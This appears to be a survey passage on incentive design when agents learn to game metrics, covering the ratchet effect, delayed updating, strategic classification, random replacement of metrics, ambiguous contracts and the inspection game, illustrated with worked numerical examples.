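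The payoffs of agents that learn are harder to infer. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies how to lead a no-regret learner to the benchmark outcome without knowing its payoffs, and treats the main question as whether repeated play can reveal them. According to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), it cannot in general, unless the principal knows how the agents learn or the game satisfies some regularity conditions. If she can make payments, she can learn the payoffs of any no-regret agents, even without knowing their algorithms.

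*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) explains why mean-based agents are especially hard to test. Such an agent responds to the average of the principal's past strategies, so to see how it responds to a very different strategy, the principal must play that strategy long enough to shift the average. Approximating the benchmark can take exponentially many rounds in the number of the agent's actions.

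They therefore propose a more modest target, a strategy that no small change would improve. Their algorithm moves the average in small steps and records how the agent reacts. Under assumptions that rule out degenerate games, the number of rounds it needs grows polynomially with the size of the game but exponentially with the precision the principal demands.

In the job with gaming, a principal who starts with a low bonus and raises it gradually ends up with the wrong bonus. The agent first responds to the increases by gaming, which loses her money, so she lowers the bonus again and settles for an agent that idles.

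Experimenting with a large bonus increase can mislead the principal too. Suppose she has paid a mean-based agent nothing for 100 rounds and then tries a bonus of 1. The agent idles for about 50 more rounds, until the average bonus reaches 1/3, and then games the metric for about 150. It starts to work only after 200 rounds at the new bonus, so a principal who ends the trial after 100 sees only idling and gaming.

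## When the principal also learns from the metric

The principal in the last section knew the agent's costs or tried out contracts to discover them, while the agent only reacted. Many principals learn in a more routine way, as when a firm raises a sales quota after a good year or a bank retrains its credit model on last year's applicants. An agent that understands the routine can also manipulate the principal by distorting current data to get better rules later.

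Only some agents can do this. A myopic agent considers what each action pays under the current rules and ignores how its action will change them. The no-regret learners of the previous sections are myopic, because regret is measured by comparing actions under a fixed sequence of contracts. A forward-looking agent also considers how its actions affect later contracts, and may accept a loss now to influence them. The two kinds of agent require different theorems and sometimes opposite policies.

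### The ratchet effect

Central planners used to base a factory's next target partly on its current output. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this an almost universal feature of economic planning. Managers learned to hold back output to keep the target from rising, which economists call the ratchet effect. Holding back lowers the metric, so it is not gaming in the sense used here, but it corrupts the same data.

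Weitzman took the planner's revision rule as given and worked out the factory's best plan. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, instead let the planner choose a new scheme each period based on what she has learned, without promising how she will use the information.

In a simple example using their cost function, a factory with productivity θ spends y²/(2θ) to produce y units. Ordinary factories have θ = 1 and productive ones have θ = 2, and only the factory knows which it is. In the first period the planner pays 1 per unit minus a fixed charge of 1/2. An ordinary factory makes one unit and breaks even. A productive factory earns the most in that period by making two units, but it can make one and pass for ordinary.

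| Productive factory's first-period output | First-period profit | Planner's second-period charge | Second-period profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units (reveals itself) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 unit (hides) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the factory reveals itself, the planner raises the charge until the factory keeps nothing. Hiding costs the factory 1/4 in the first period and gains it 1/2 in the second, so hiding is worthwhile whenever the factory values second-period money at more than half of first-period money.

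The last row assumes that the planner takes low output at face value. Freixas and colleagues show that if the planner instead expects factories to hide, the productive ones may all hide, or only some may, or none. Suppose half the factories are productive and every dollar paid out costs society an extra dollar in distortions. If the planner has learned nothing by the second period, the best bonus in that period is 6/7, which leaves a productive factory a profit of 0.37. All productive factories hide if they value second-period money at more than 68% of first-period money. Between 50% and 68%, only some hide, and below 50%, none do.

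The planner can get productive factories to reveal themselves by offering a larger first-period bonus. At a bonus of b, hiding its productivity costs a productive factory b²/4, so a factory that values both periods equally will reveal itself once the bonus reaches about 1.41. If the planner knew every factory's productivity, the best bonus would be 1. She may prefer to set first-period terms that ordinary factories cannot meet, because a productive factory would then have to shut down to hide.

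With only two types of factory, the principal can learn which type it faces, but only by paying a lot. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study a regulated firm whose efficiency can take any value in a range. They prove that no first-period scheme gets every type to reveal itself, because a firm can always pretend to be very slightly less efficient than it is. In the factory example, a factory with θ = 2 that pretends to have θ = 1.99 loses 0.000025 in the first period and gains 0.005 in the second. If it makes the lie ten times smaller, the gain falls tenfold but the loss falls a hundredfold. Small lies therefore always benefit the factory, unless it cares almost nothing about the future.

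Commitment would solve the problem. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator who can commit does best to offer the same scheme twice and ignore what she learned in between. But she will want to break that promise as soon as she has the information, and her successor may not feel bound by it. Freixas and colleagues see the same problem inside firms, where a typist who works efficiently is soon assigned more typing.

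Private information is not essential either. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Bhaskar assumes that both sides are initially equally unsure how hard the job is. If the agent secretly shirks, the principal concludes that the job is hard and sets easier terms. To prevent shirking, she has to offer steeper incentives. These tempt the agent to overwork today, since it can quit if she concludes that the job is easy.

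All these results assume a forward-looking agent. A myopic learner would not hold back, because in the first period hiding simply earns 1/4 less. But suppose a factory goes through many such two-period relationships, each with a new and trusting planner, and scores "hide" and "reveal" by their totals over both periods. Hiding then earns 3/4 against 1/2, and any no-regret learner ends up hiding. So an agent can learn to ratchet by trial and error if it adds up its payoffs over a long enough period. (A later section covers laboratory tests of the ratchet effect.)

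### Making the principal wait

The same motive can revive gaming under a bonus that ought to deter it. Take the job from the first section, in which the agent idles, games or works, and suppose the principal does not know what work costs the agent. She looks for the lowest bonus that makes it work. At a bonus of 0.8, a myopic agent works and earns 0.3 a round, so the principal keeps lowering the bonus until it is just above 2/3 and the agent earns only 1/6. A forward-looking agent may prefer to game at 0.8. It earns 0.07 less a round, but the principal sees a lower pass rate and may infer that 0.8 is too little. If she raises the bonus to 0.9, the agent recovers its loss in one round of work.

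A principal who cannot promise to ignore what she learns may still be able to promise to wait. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, analyse an agent that values a payoff one round away at a fraction γ of its size, perhaps because it may leave before then. If the principal acts only on results at least D rounds old, today's action changes nothing until then. When payoffs vary by at most 1 a round, everything after that point is worth at most

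γ^D / (1 − γ)

to the agent today, so it will not give up more than this amount to influence her. For the agent above, the sacrifice is 0.07. If γ is 0.9, a delay of about 50 rounds makes the sacrifice pointless. If γ is 0.99, the delay has to be about 730 rounds. And if the agent values the future as much as the present, no delay is long enough.

Even with a long delay, the agent can still give misleading answers near the threshold of 2/3, where it loses almost nothing by doing so. The principal therefore needs a learning method that tolerates errors near the thresholds. Waiting also slows her down. The crude way to wait is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, which can multiply her total loss relative to the benchmark by D. Haghtalab and colleagues do better by planning experiments in batches. When a seller sets prices for T rounds without knowing demand, her total loss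 grows as √T + 1/(1 − γ), apart from logarithmic factors, so the buyer's patience adds a one-off loss.

Their main algorithms require the principal to know γ. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) also uses delay, but the principal does not know γ or either side's payoff function, and the agent can lie about its private circumstances in every round. The paper's algorithm still keeps the principal's total loss to order √T, again apart from logarithmic factors.

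Waiting requires commitment, and a principal who can't resist using a good result may not be able to resist using it early. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party who holds the data back. But waiting also leads to more gaming when the agent is a myopic learner. Because of the lag described in the last section, each round that the principal waits before raising a bonus from 1/2 to 1 adds half a round of gaming by a mean-based agent after the raise. She should revise slowly if the agent is forward-looking and quickly if it only learns from experience, but she may not be able to tell from the scores alone which kind of agent she has.

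### Strategic classification and the speed of adaptation

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns strategic classification, in which people alter their features to get a favorable result from a decision rule. For example, a loan applicant might open several credit cards to raise their credit score. The decision-maker is the principal, the features are her metric, and the true value is what she is trying to predict, such as whether the applicant will repay. An alteration is gaming when it leaves the true value unchanged.

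In the standard model, the decision-maker leads by announcing a rule, and people best-respond to it. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue that the order of play depends on who adapts faster, and that the slower side is in effect the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so the designer has to choose a filter that will still work after they have adapted. If instead the filter retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week, the filter will adjust to whatever they write, so they should choose emails that will do well after it has adjusted.

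Groups of ride-share drivers have logged off together to make the platform's pricing algorithm register a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on.

Zrnic and colleagues prove two results for agents that learn without regret, provided that one side adapts much faster than the other. Average play approaches the equilibrium in which the principal leads if she is slower, and the one in which the agents lead if she is faster. The first result needs only myopic learners, but the second needs agents that judge each action by what it earns after the principal has updated her rule. If she updates quickly, simple learners can do this without foresight and still behave as if they looked ahead. For example, a spammer who counts clicks once a week is already measuring how his messages fare against the retrained filter.

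Surprisingly, both sides may prefer the agents to lead. In one of the paper's examples, the principal predicts an outcome from applicants' features by linear regression. Take a single feature with variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1, and let applicants inflate the feature by up to 2 units. If they all inflate it by m and she gives it weight w, her expected loss beyond unavoidable noise is

(1 − w)²/2 + (mw)²/2

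and each applicant's predicted outcome rises by mw.

| | Principal leads | Applicants lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation m | 2 | 1 |
| Weight w | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Applicants' gain | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Principal's loss | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When the principal leads, she knows that applicants will inflate the feature by the full 2 units whatever weight she gives it, so she nearly ignores it. When the applicants lead, they know that if they inflate the feature by m units, her best weight is 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is then m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1, so they inflate it by only 1 unit to keep her relying on the feature.

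This result depends on the regression having no constant term and on everyone sharing the same inflation, which a constant term could subtract. This objection doesn't apply to the paper's second example, which uses logistic regression, because only the applicants who deserve a negative decision alter their features. In that example too, both sides do at least as well when the applicants lead.

Zrnic and colleagues also treat the applicants as a single player, which is harder to defend. An individual applicant has almost no influence on the weight, so at a weight of 0.5 each would gain by inflating the feature by 2 instead of 1. If they all do so, a fast principal cuts the weight to 0.2, which returns everyone to the outcome in the first column. The applicants would therefore have to coordinate, as the drivers did, to get the moderate outcome.

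### Hiding the rule

A principal might try keeping her rule secret so that people can't use their knowledge of it to game it. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, ask whether secrecy reduces her mistakes when people can still see her past rules. University applicants, for example, may know last year's cutoff scores but not this year's.

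In the model, a new person arrives each round and tries to pass. A manipulation graph shows how people can change their apparent features. Its nodes are the possible sets of features, and an arrow runs from one node to another if a person with the first set can make it look like the second. The largest number of arrows leading into any one node is k_in, which measures how many different sets of features can be made to look the same. The principal sees only the altered features and, afterwards, whether the person deserved to pass. Some rule in her set of candidates would classify everyone correctly if they all knew it and best-responded.

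When the current rule is secret, people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. Here γ measures memory, not patience as in the work on delay. People are myopic, meaning that each cares only about one decision and doesn't try to influence later rules.

Secrecy increases the number of mistakes that the principal can be forced to make by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) or k_in, depending on the case. Shao and colleagues give an algorithm whose mistakes grow by at most the product of these two factors, ignoring logarithmic terms. It is not known whether both factors can apply in full at once.

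The memory factor γ is another form of the lag from the last section. Suppose an applicant can present either of two sets of features, left or right. The principal has long accepted only left, then learns that she should accept only right and switches. If the rule is public, the next applicant presents right and passes. If it is secret, applicants keep presenting left until the new rule makes up half of their weighted average. The principal wrongly rejects the next 7 deserving applicants if γ is 0.9, and the next 69 if γ is 0.99.

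The factor k_in comes from what the principal learns when she rejects someone. When applicants know the rule and see that no change would get them accepted, they have no reason to alter their features, so the principal sees their real features and learns whom she is wrongly rejecting. When they have to guess the rule, some alteration usually looks slightly better to them than none. Three different kinds of applicant may then present the same altered features, and she can't tell which kind she should have accepted.

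The remedy is again to slow down. One of the paper's algorithms changes its rule only after a fixed number of mistakes, which is 12 when γ is 0.9. This delay gives backward-looking people time to catch up with the current rule, whereas Haghtalab and colleagues delay so that a forward-looking agent has nothing to gain from deception.

Shao and colleagues explain that the standard definition of regret fits this setting badly, which complicates the natural step of replacing the weighted average with a no-regret learner. Regret assumes that the same actions are available in every round, but here each person starts with different features and can reach different alternatives. Sleeping regret addresses this by comparing each action only over the rounds in which it was available. But regret bounds also grow with the number of possible actions, and the number of possible feature sets may be enormous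 or infinite, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

Two kinds of mean-based agents, those that use multiplicative weights and those that occasionally explore at random, can cause an unlimited number of mistakes even if there are only two candidate rules, each person has at most three options, and the principal already uses the right rule. But the error rate can still fall towards zero. Suppose that in round t a person chooses at random with probability 1/√t, each of three options is equally likely, and one of them leads to a mistake. The principal then makes about 67 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and about 670 in a million.

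The case against secrecy is limited to principals who do not randomise and who face the worst possible sequence of people. It also assumes that people can observe the old rules, so it does not cover a principal who keeps her criteria vague all along. The next section discusses that case.

### A budget for manipulation

A principal's loss should depend on how far the agent can distort the data without losing more than it gains. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, analyze this relationship for a forward-looking agent. The agent has a private type ζ, a number that affects both sides' costs. In each of T rounds, the principal sees the agent's action with some random noise, forms an estimate z of the type, and uses that estimate in her incentive rule. The agent knows how she forms the estimate.

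Let m be the amount by which the agent departs from its myopic best response. Its expected cost in a round is then

D · m² + q · (z − z\*)²

plus a constant. The first term is the price of deviating today. The second shows what the agent would like the principal to believe, which is z\* and never the truth, unless ζ is zero. In one of the paper's cases, D is 13/9, q is 1/13 and z\* is 3ζ, so an agent of type 1 would like to pass for a 3.

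Suppose the principal estimates the type from the average of all past actions, corrected for how a myopic agent would respond. If the agent adds 0.1 to its action in every round, her estimate rises from 1 to about 1.22. Each round, the agent loses 0.014 from the deviation and gains 0.063 from her higher estimate. Its best constant deviation is about 0.18, which raises her estimate to 1.4.

Güçlü and colleagues cap the total price of deviating, the sum of D · m² over all rounds, at a manipulation budget C_T. They measure the principal's regret against what she would achieve if she knew the type and could choose both actions herself. For the best possible way of learning, in the worst case, this regret grows in proportion to

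max( log T, min( C_T, T ) )

With no budget, the agent is myopic, and the principal's regret comes only from having to learn from noisy data. Her squared error after t rounds is about 1/t, which adds up to about log T over T rounds. A budget that grows as √T raises her total regret to order √T, but her average regret per round still vanishes. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does her regret, and she never reaches the benchmark however long she learns.

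The principal cannot simply correct for the exaggeration by reading 1.4 as 1. The lower bound proves this with an argument about imitation. Take two nearby types, A and B, such that A would like to pass for B, and suppose the principal has a way of learning that works very well against both. Then she estimates each type accurately, and neither manipulates much. But A can copy B's behaviour exactly by adding a constant to its actions. The principal then sees the same data as she would from B and concludes that she is facing B. If the two types differ by a small amount g, the imitation lowers A's payoff in each round by an amount proportional to g² and raises it by an amount proportional to g. For a suitable g, the imitation fits the budget and leaves A better off, so A was not behaving sensibly before, which contradicts the assumption. Laffont and Tirole's regulated firms lie for the same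 reason, since they gain much more from a small lie than they lose.

The part of the lower bound that depends on the budget requires a forward-looking agent, but not a perfect one. When the budget is large, this part still holds even if the agent misses a fixed share of the possible gain in every round. The upper bound of log T + C_T holds for any agent that stays within the budget, rational or not. The principal achieves it without knowing the budget, by using the corrected average described above, limited to the range of possible types.

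This result is bleaker than the one for delayed feedback because the agent here is patient. It values all rounds equally, so delay would not remove its motive to manipulate the metric. Güçlü and colleagues also vary only how the principal learns and keep the form of the incentive rule fixed, which leaves open whether a different rule would protect her better.

They also show that some manipulation can help the principal. In their example, she uses a poor learning rule based only on the latest action, and it makes only part of the correction. As a result, her estimate averages 0.46 when a myopic agent's true type is 1. The agent wants her to believe its type is 3, so it pushes her estimate up, closer to the true value. With a budget of 0.0003 a round, it raises the estimate to 0.48, and the principal's regret falls.

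By the paper's formula, manipulation lowers the principal's regret by at most 0.3%, and raises it once the budget exceeds about 0.0012 a round. At 0.01 a round, her regret is about 6% higher than with no manipulation. She would gain far more by switching to the corrected average, which would bring her average regret down to zero over time against a myopic agent.

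## Long-term contracts when the agent can discover how to game

In the last section, only the principal had to learn, but often the agent also has to learn how to distort the metric. Under Jack Welch, General Electric introduced a system in which colleagues rated one another. For the first few years it separated good managers from poor ones, but employees gradually learned to arrange their feedback so that everyone got a good rating. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) cites this case and models an agent that finds out what a metric misses by neglecting part of its job and seeing whether anyone notices. The agent looks ahead, so it takes that risk only if the knowledge will be valuable enough later.

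### What the agent gains by shirking

The job has two tasks, and the principal needs both done. She cannot see the agent's effort, but each period she sees whether the job succeeded and whether the agent passed a metric. An agent that does both tasks always succeeds and passes. Each metric is more sensitive to one of the tasks, called the critical task. An agent that does only the critical task passes the metric with probability p, while one that does only the other task always fails it. At first nobody knows which task is critical, and both are equally likely.

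An agent that skips a task at random therefore has a p/2 chance of getting away with it. If it does, it learns which task is critical, and the principal does not know that it has learned this. From then on, it can skip the noncritical task with a probability p of getting away with it.

No court can verify the output or the metric, so the incentives depend on the value of the relationship. Economists call this a relational contract. The principal ends the relationship if she detects shirking. Li and colleagues show that it is enough to consider contracts in which the agent receives the whole surplus as a flat wage and works only to keep the job.

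Let s be the surplus from a period of full work, c the effort cost that the agent saves by doing one task instead of two, and γ the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. If the principal never changes the metric, then

value of always working = s / (1 − γ)

value of knowing the critical task and always skipping the other = (s + c) / (1 − pγ)

The shirker earns more each period but discounts the future by pγ, because it keeps its job only with probability p. The difference between the two values is the information rent, what the knowledge is worth to an agent that uses it.

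For example, suppose that full work costs the agent 1 and produces output worth 2, and that doing one task costs 0.2. Then s is 1 and c is 0.8. If p is 0.9 and γ is 0.65, always working is worth 2.86 and informed shirking is worth 4.34, so the information rent is 1.48. An agent that doesn't know the critical task gets 1.8 from skipping one at random and has a 45% chance of going on to earn the 4.34. Shirking is therefore worth 1.8 + 0.45 × 0.65 × 4.34, or 3.07, which is more than the 2.86 from working, so the agent shirks. If it learned nothing from a successful attempt, shirking once would be worth only 2.64, and it would keep working.

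### Replacing the metric at random

The principal can replace the metric at the end of any period, at a cost. The critical tasks of different metrics are unrelated, so the agent can't use what it knew about the old metric to learn about the new one. The only benefit of replacement is that it makes the agent's knowledge obsolete, since it does not make the agent more productive.

Li and colleagues prove that the best policy depends on how much the two sides value the future. The table applies their conditions to the example, with a replacement cost of 0.1.

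| Value of next period's payoff (γ) | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.70 or more | Keep the same metric for ever |
| 0.68 | Replace it with probability 12% each period |
| 0.65 | Replace it with probability 44% each period |
| 0.64 | Replace it with probability 67% each period |
| Below 0.63 | End the relationship |

A patient agent has too much to lose by shirking, and no policy can keep a very impatient one working. Between these extremes, the threat of replacement keeps the agent working if replacement is cheap enough. At 0.65, the threat reduces the information rent from 1.48 to 0.93, which is just enough to prevent shirking.

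The reason to keep the probability of replacing metrics constant is less obvious. A shirker may lose its job in any period, so it values postponed rewards less than an honest worker does. If the principal had to deter shirking only in the first period, it would therefore do best to replace metrics often at first and then stop, so that most of the surplus came later. But the agent would then start shirking once the replacements stopped. The same problem arises in every later period, and only a policy with a constant probability solves it throughout.

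Under the optimal policy, the agent never games the metrics, and the principal replaces them while they still work. Li and colleagues see a parallel in General Electric, which overhauled its evaluation system from time to time beginning in the 1970s. The parallel is loose because the company did this to shift attention between goals such as profitability and quality control, not in response to gaming.

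### When experience alone teaches the agent

An agent may also learn what a metric misses by doing the job. Li and colleagues analyse a variant in which the agent learns the critical task with a fixed probability each period, whether it shirks or not, and then games the metric until the principal replaces the metric. If this is the main way of learning, the best policy is to keep each metric for a fixed number of periods, because the agent cannot speed up its learning. A fixed date would be a mistake if the agent learned mainly by shirking, because the agent would then be most tempted to explore when a metric was new.

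Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of learning the critical task each period, and an informed agent gets away with gaming 90% of the time. An agent still in the job has no chance of being informed in the first period, a 20% chance in the second, 35% in the third and 46% in the fourth. If the principal pays only for successes, values next period's profit at 90% of this period's and spends 60% of a good period's profit on each replacement, then under the paper's rule she replaces the metric every four periods. The agent then games in about a quarter of all periods.

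The principal gives up each metric while it would still bring in about 95% of a good period's profit, because an informed agent may fail, and in this model a failure ends the relationship. The rule does not account for any temptation the agent has to learn faster by shirking. When both kinds of learning matter, Li and colleagues have no simple formula, but numerical methods can find the best policy.

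In this variant, gaming recurs under the best contract, and the principal accepts it because preventing it would leave the principal worse off. Li and colleagues think this fits the United States job-training programme (covered in a later section), where officials changed the measures only after training centres had learned to game them.

### When there is no other metric

Sometimes output is the only useful measure, and one task matters more than the other for producing it. The principal can't change that, but she can find out which task is critical and tell the agent. This also eliminates the information rent, because an agent won't risk its job to discover what the principal may soon announce. However, an agent that knows which task is critical is harder to persuade to do the other one.

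If the critical task alone produces good output with probability 0.9 in the example, an agent that knows which task is critical will do both tasks only if γ is at least 0.89, while an agent that doesn't know will do both if γ is at least 0.70. The principal should keep the critical task secret when γ is between these values. Secrecy works better here than it did for the hidden classifiers in the last section, because the agent has to risk its job to learn anything.

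When γ is below 0.70, secrecy is no longer enough. Suppose a period in which the agent does only the critical task yields a surplus of 0.9 instead of 1. For γ between 0.62 and 0.70, the principal does best to reveal the critical task with a constant probability each period and, once she has revealed it, to ask for that task alone. At γ = 0.65 the probability is about 45%, so full effort lasts just over two periods on average. Below 0.62 she should reveal the task at the start, unless the agent is so impatient that it will not work at all.

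An organisation that follows the random policy will almost certainly decline, and two identical organisations may decline at different times. The agent would not have done both tasks in the early periods without the prospect of the announcement, so the decline need not reflect bad management, even if it looks that way to an outsider.

### What the deterrence result depends on

The principal has to replace working metrics, at a cost, even when the agent has done nothing wrong. She does so only to protect her reputation, because if she skips a replacement that was due, the agent stops cooperating and she loses more than she saved. The agent must therefore be able to tell when a replacement is due, and Li and colleagues assume that this is decided by a random draw both sides can see. If the draw were private, she could skip a replacement and claim that none was due.

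She also needs a supply of metrics with unrelated weaknesses. Li and colleagues assume the supply is infinite, and suggest that in practice a principal can change the period over which she measures results, or change the agent's supervisor. But a principal who alternates between two metrics gains much less, because what the agent learned about gaming the old metric becomes useful again when she returns to it. She also gains much less if the new metric has the same weakness as the old one, as quarterly and annual versions of one measure may well have.

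A less obvious assumption behind the main result is that a failed job does so much damage that the principal would rather end the relationship than let the agent do only one task. In the example with γ at 0.65, her loss from a failure must be at least about 35 times the surplus from a good period. That may be reasonable for aircraft maintenance but not for most sales jobs.

Replacing the metric still helps when the metric is noisy, but noise lets the agent learn more. If honest workers sometimes fail the metric, a failure no longer proves that the agent shirked, so the agent can keep its job and learn from failures too. If doing only the critical task passes the metric 90% of the time, an agent that does one task and fails can be 91% sure that the other task is critical. Surprisingly, Li and colleagues find that it may be better to replace the metric after a pass than after a failure. A failure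 is more likely if the agent is shirking, but a shirker that has just passed knows more and has more to lose from a new metric.

The principal must also know that gaming is possible. In *Loopholes*, Jehiel and Newman (2009) study principals who infer what agents can do from the behaviour of earlier agents. A contract without loopholes deters all cheating, so later principals see none and learn little about whether it is feasible. In a seminar abstract on this model, Newman (2009) describes the resulting cycle. Contracts become more complex until they are so costly, and cheating seems so unlikely, that principals return to simple contracts with loopholes, and cheating starts again.

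### If the agent only reacts to past reward

Random replacement deters an agent that foresees it, but if the agent reacts only to past rewards, replacement can only disrupt gaming that has already begun. The following calculations are illustrations, not published results. They use the same numbers as before but assume that a failure doesn't end the relationship.

Suppose an agent repeats whatever worked last time and returns to full work after a failure. If it once skips a task by accident and gets away with it, it keeps skipping the task for another ten periods on average when the metric never changes. The average falls to 3.4 periods if the principal replaces the metric with probability 44% each period, and to 1.8 if the principal replaces it every period. Skipping can continue even then because the task that the agent keeps doing is critical for half of all new metrics.

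Replacing the metric has a larger effect on an agent that judges each action by its average payoff over many metrics. Suppose the principal pays a bonus whenever the job succeeds and the agent passes the metric. Under a permanent metric, doing the critical task alone earns the bonus 90% of the time, so the agent would do better by doing both tasks only if the bonus were above 8, and the job is worth only 2. If the metric changes often, doing either task alone earns the bonus 45% of the time, and a bonus of about 1.45 is enough. The agent then learns to do both tasks even though it never anticipates a replacement.

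This requires the principal to change metrics faster than the agent adapts to them. If each metric lasts a long time and the agent forgets quickly, the agent can learn to game every new one. If it forgets slowly, it may keep a habit long after the metric that rewarded it is gone, like the mean-based agents that Guruganesh and colleagues studied, which keep working after the pay stops. Randomizing the replacement dates makes little difference to such an agent.

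Li and colleagues propose that a principal who doesn't know the right replacement rate can find it by trial and error, raising the rate when agents perform badly and lowering it when they perform well. The lag undermines this approach too. When agents adapt slowly, their current performance partly reflects earlier rates, so she may lower the rate too far before any gaming shows up.

### Deliberately vague incentive schemes

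A principal can also leave the agent unsure which metric will count in the current period. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, reasoning that candidates who cannot predict the questions have to study the whole syllabus. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when this uncertainty benefits the principal.

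In one model, the agent knows how to game from the start. It has two tasks and finds one easier, but the principal does not know which. She wants balanced effort and has a noisy measure of each task. If she pays the same rate for both scores, the agent puts all its effort into the easier task. If she knew which task was harder, she could correct this by paying more for it. No menu of open contracts with linear pay can get both types of agent to work on both tasks, because the contract that persuades one type to balance its effort is even more attractive to the other type, which finds the better-paid task easier.

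Under the vague scheme, the principal commits to tossing a coin after the agent has worked, to decide which score earns the higher rate. An agent that has worked on only one task faces a gamble, and if it dislikes risk, it can insure itself by working on both. In the simplest version only the score chosen by the coin counts, at a rate β. If the agent works on both tasks, the gap between its two efforts is then

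ln λ / (rβ)

where λ is the cost of the harder task relative to the easier one and r measures the agent's dislike of risk. The gap shrinks as the agent becomes more risk-averse or the stakes rise, and it grows with the difference in cost.

Suppose the harder task costs the agent 20% more, r is 4, the noise in each score has a variance of 0.02, and the principal values the smaller of the two efforts twice as highly as the larger. At a rate of 0.75, the agent puts about 40% of its effort into the harder task. By the paper's formulas, the principal earns about 0.066, compared with 0.057 under the best open menu and 0.086 if she knew which task the agent preferred.

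Vagueness exposes the agent to more risk, and the principal must pay the agent for bearing it. Most of the extra cost in this example comes from noise. The noise costs 0.023 because the principal pays a high rate on a single score. An open contract that paid equal rates on both scores and drew the same total effort would reduce this cost to 0.009. The coin costs only 0.001, since the agent has nearly insured itself against it.

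The ranking of the two schemes is easily reversed. If the agent were a quarter as risk-averse and the scores four times as noisy, the open menu would earn the same as before, but even the best vague scheme would earn only about 0.047. Ederer and colleagues find that vagueness tends to do better when the agent only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, and the principal cares a great deal about balance between the tasks. Small or highly correlated measurement errors also favor vagueness. Openness always does better if the principal knows which task the agent prefers, or if she cares less about balance than the agent does about avoiding the harder task.

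The principal does not need to commit to the odds in advance, because the agent behaves the same way if she chooses them while it works. If she instead chooses the pay rule after seeing the scores, the agent has an even stronger incentive to balance its effort, because she will tend to give the lower rate to whichever task it has favoured.

But the coin works only if the agent dislikes risk, and a learning agent may not. A no-regret learner that adds up its money payoffs finds that both tasks earn the same on average, so it settles on the one that takes less effort, just as it would without the coin. Frequently replacing a pass-or-fail metric works better on such an agent because it lowers the average payoff from doing only one task.

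More recent work replaces the coin with uncertainty that has no stated odds. In *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), the principal announces a set of possible contracts, and the agent judges each action by the worst of them. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) examines sets limited to a fixed number of contracts, because large sets become unwieldy. The threat is credible only if the principal is indifferent among all the contracts in the set once the agent has responded, since otherwise the agent could predict which one she would use. An agent that learns only from the pay it receives would never react to contracts she announces but does not apply.

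## Audits and sanctions when both sides learn

A principal can also check some of the agent's results and punish any gaming she finds. Even a backward-looking agent can learn from an audit, whereas it can't learn from a threat she never carries out. In the three-action job, suppose she audits a third of all passes and withholds the bonus if the agent gamed. A bonus just above 1/2 then makes the agent work, compared with 2/3 without audits. She saves 1/6 a round on the bonus, so auditing is worthwhile if each audit costs less than 1/2.

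But once the agent always works, audits find nothing. The principal then saves money by stopping them, and the agent again benefits from gaming the metric. Game theorists call this conflict the inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the early work to the 1960s, when researchers studied how to verify arms-control treaties. George Tsebelis later applied the game to law enforcement.

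### A larger penalty, the same rate of gaming

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) uses four payoffs. An agent gains g by gaming the metric and pays a penalty p if an auditor checks. The auditor, who may be the principal or someone the principal employs, pays k for each audit and earns r for each agent caught gaming.

| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
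|---|---|---|
| Agent games | Agent g − p, auditor r − k | Agent g, auditor 0 |
| Agent is honest | Agent 0, auditor −k | Agent 0, auditor 0 |

The penalty for gaming the metric exceeds the agent's gain from it, and the auditor's reward for catching it exceeds the cost of an audit. For every combination of actions, one side would do better by switching. If the agent is honest, the auditor should stop checking. If she stops, the agent should game the metric, and then she should check again. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both sides randomise.

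Let x be the probability of gaming and y the probability of an audit. An audit earns the auditor rx − k on average, and gaming earns the agent g − py. Each side randomises only if its two actions pay the same, so both expressions must be zero:

x\* = k/r and y\* = g/p

The rate of gaming depends only on the auditor's payoffs, and the rate of auditing depends only on the agent's. For example, we can compare two penalties when g = 5, k = 5 and r = 10.

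| | p = 6 | p = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 50% | 50% |
| Auditing | 83% | 20% |
| Rounds with undetected gaming | 8% | 40% |

A larger penalty leaves the rate of gaming unchanged because auditors respond to it. If gaming fell below 50%, audits would cost more than they earned, so auditors would check less until gaming became profitable again. In this example, the larger penalty makes undetected gaming five times as common. To reduce gaming, the principal has to change the auditor's incentives. For instance, raising r to 20 would halve the rate of gaming.

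Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent as if it were part of nature. A driver deciding whether to speed may treat the chance of getting caught as fixed, but that chance depends on how many other drivers speed.

### Which audits have this structure

The paradox holds only if the auditor decides case by case whether to audit, recognises gaming whenever she looks, and gains the same from catching it whatever the penalty. Many real audits depart from these conditions in ways that make the penalty matter again.

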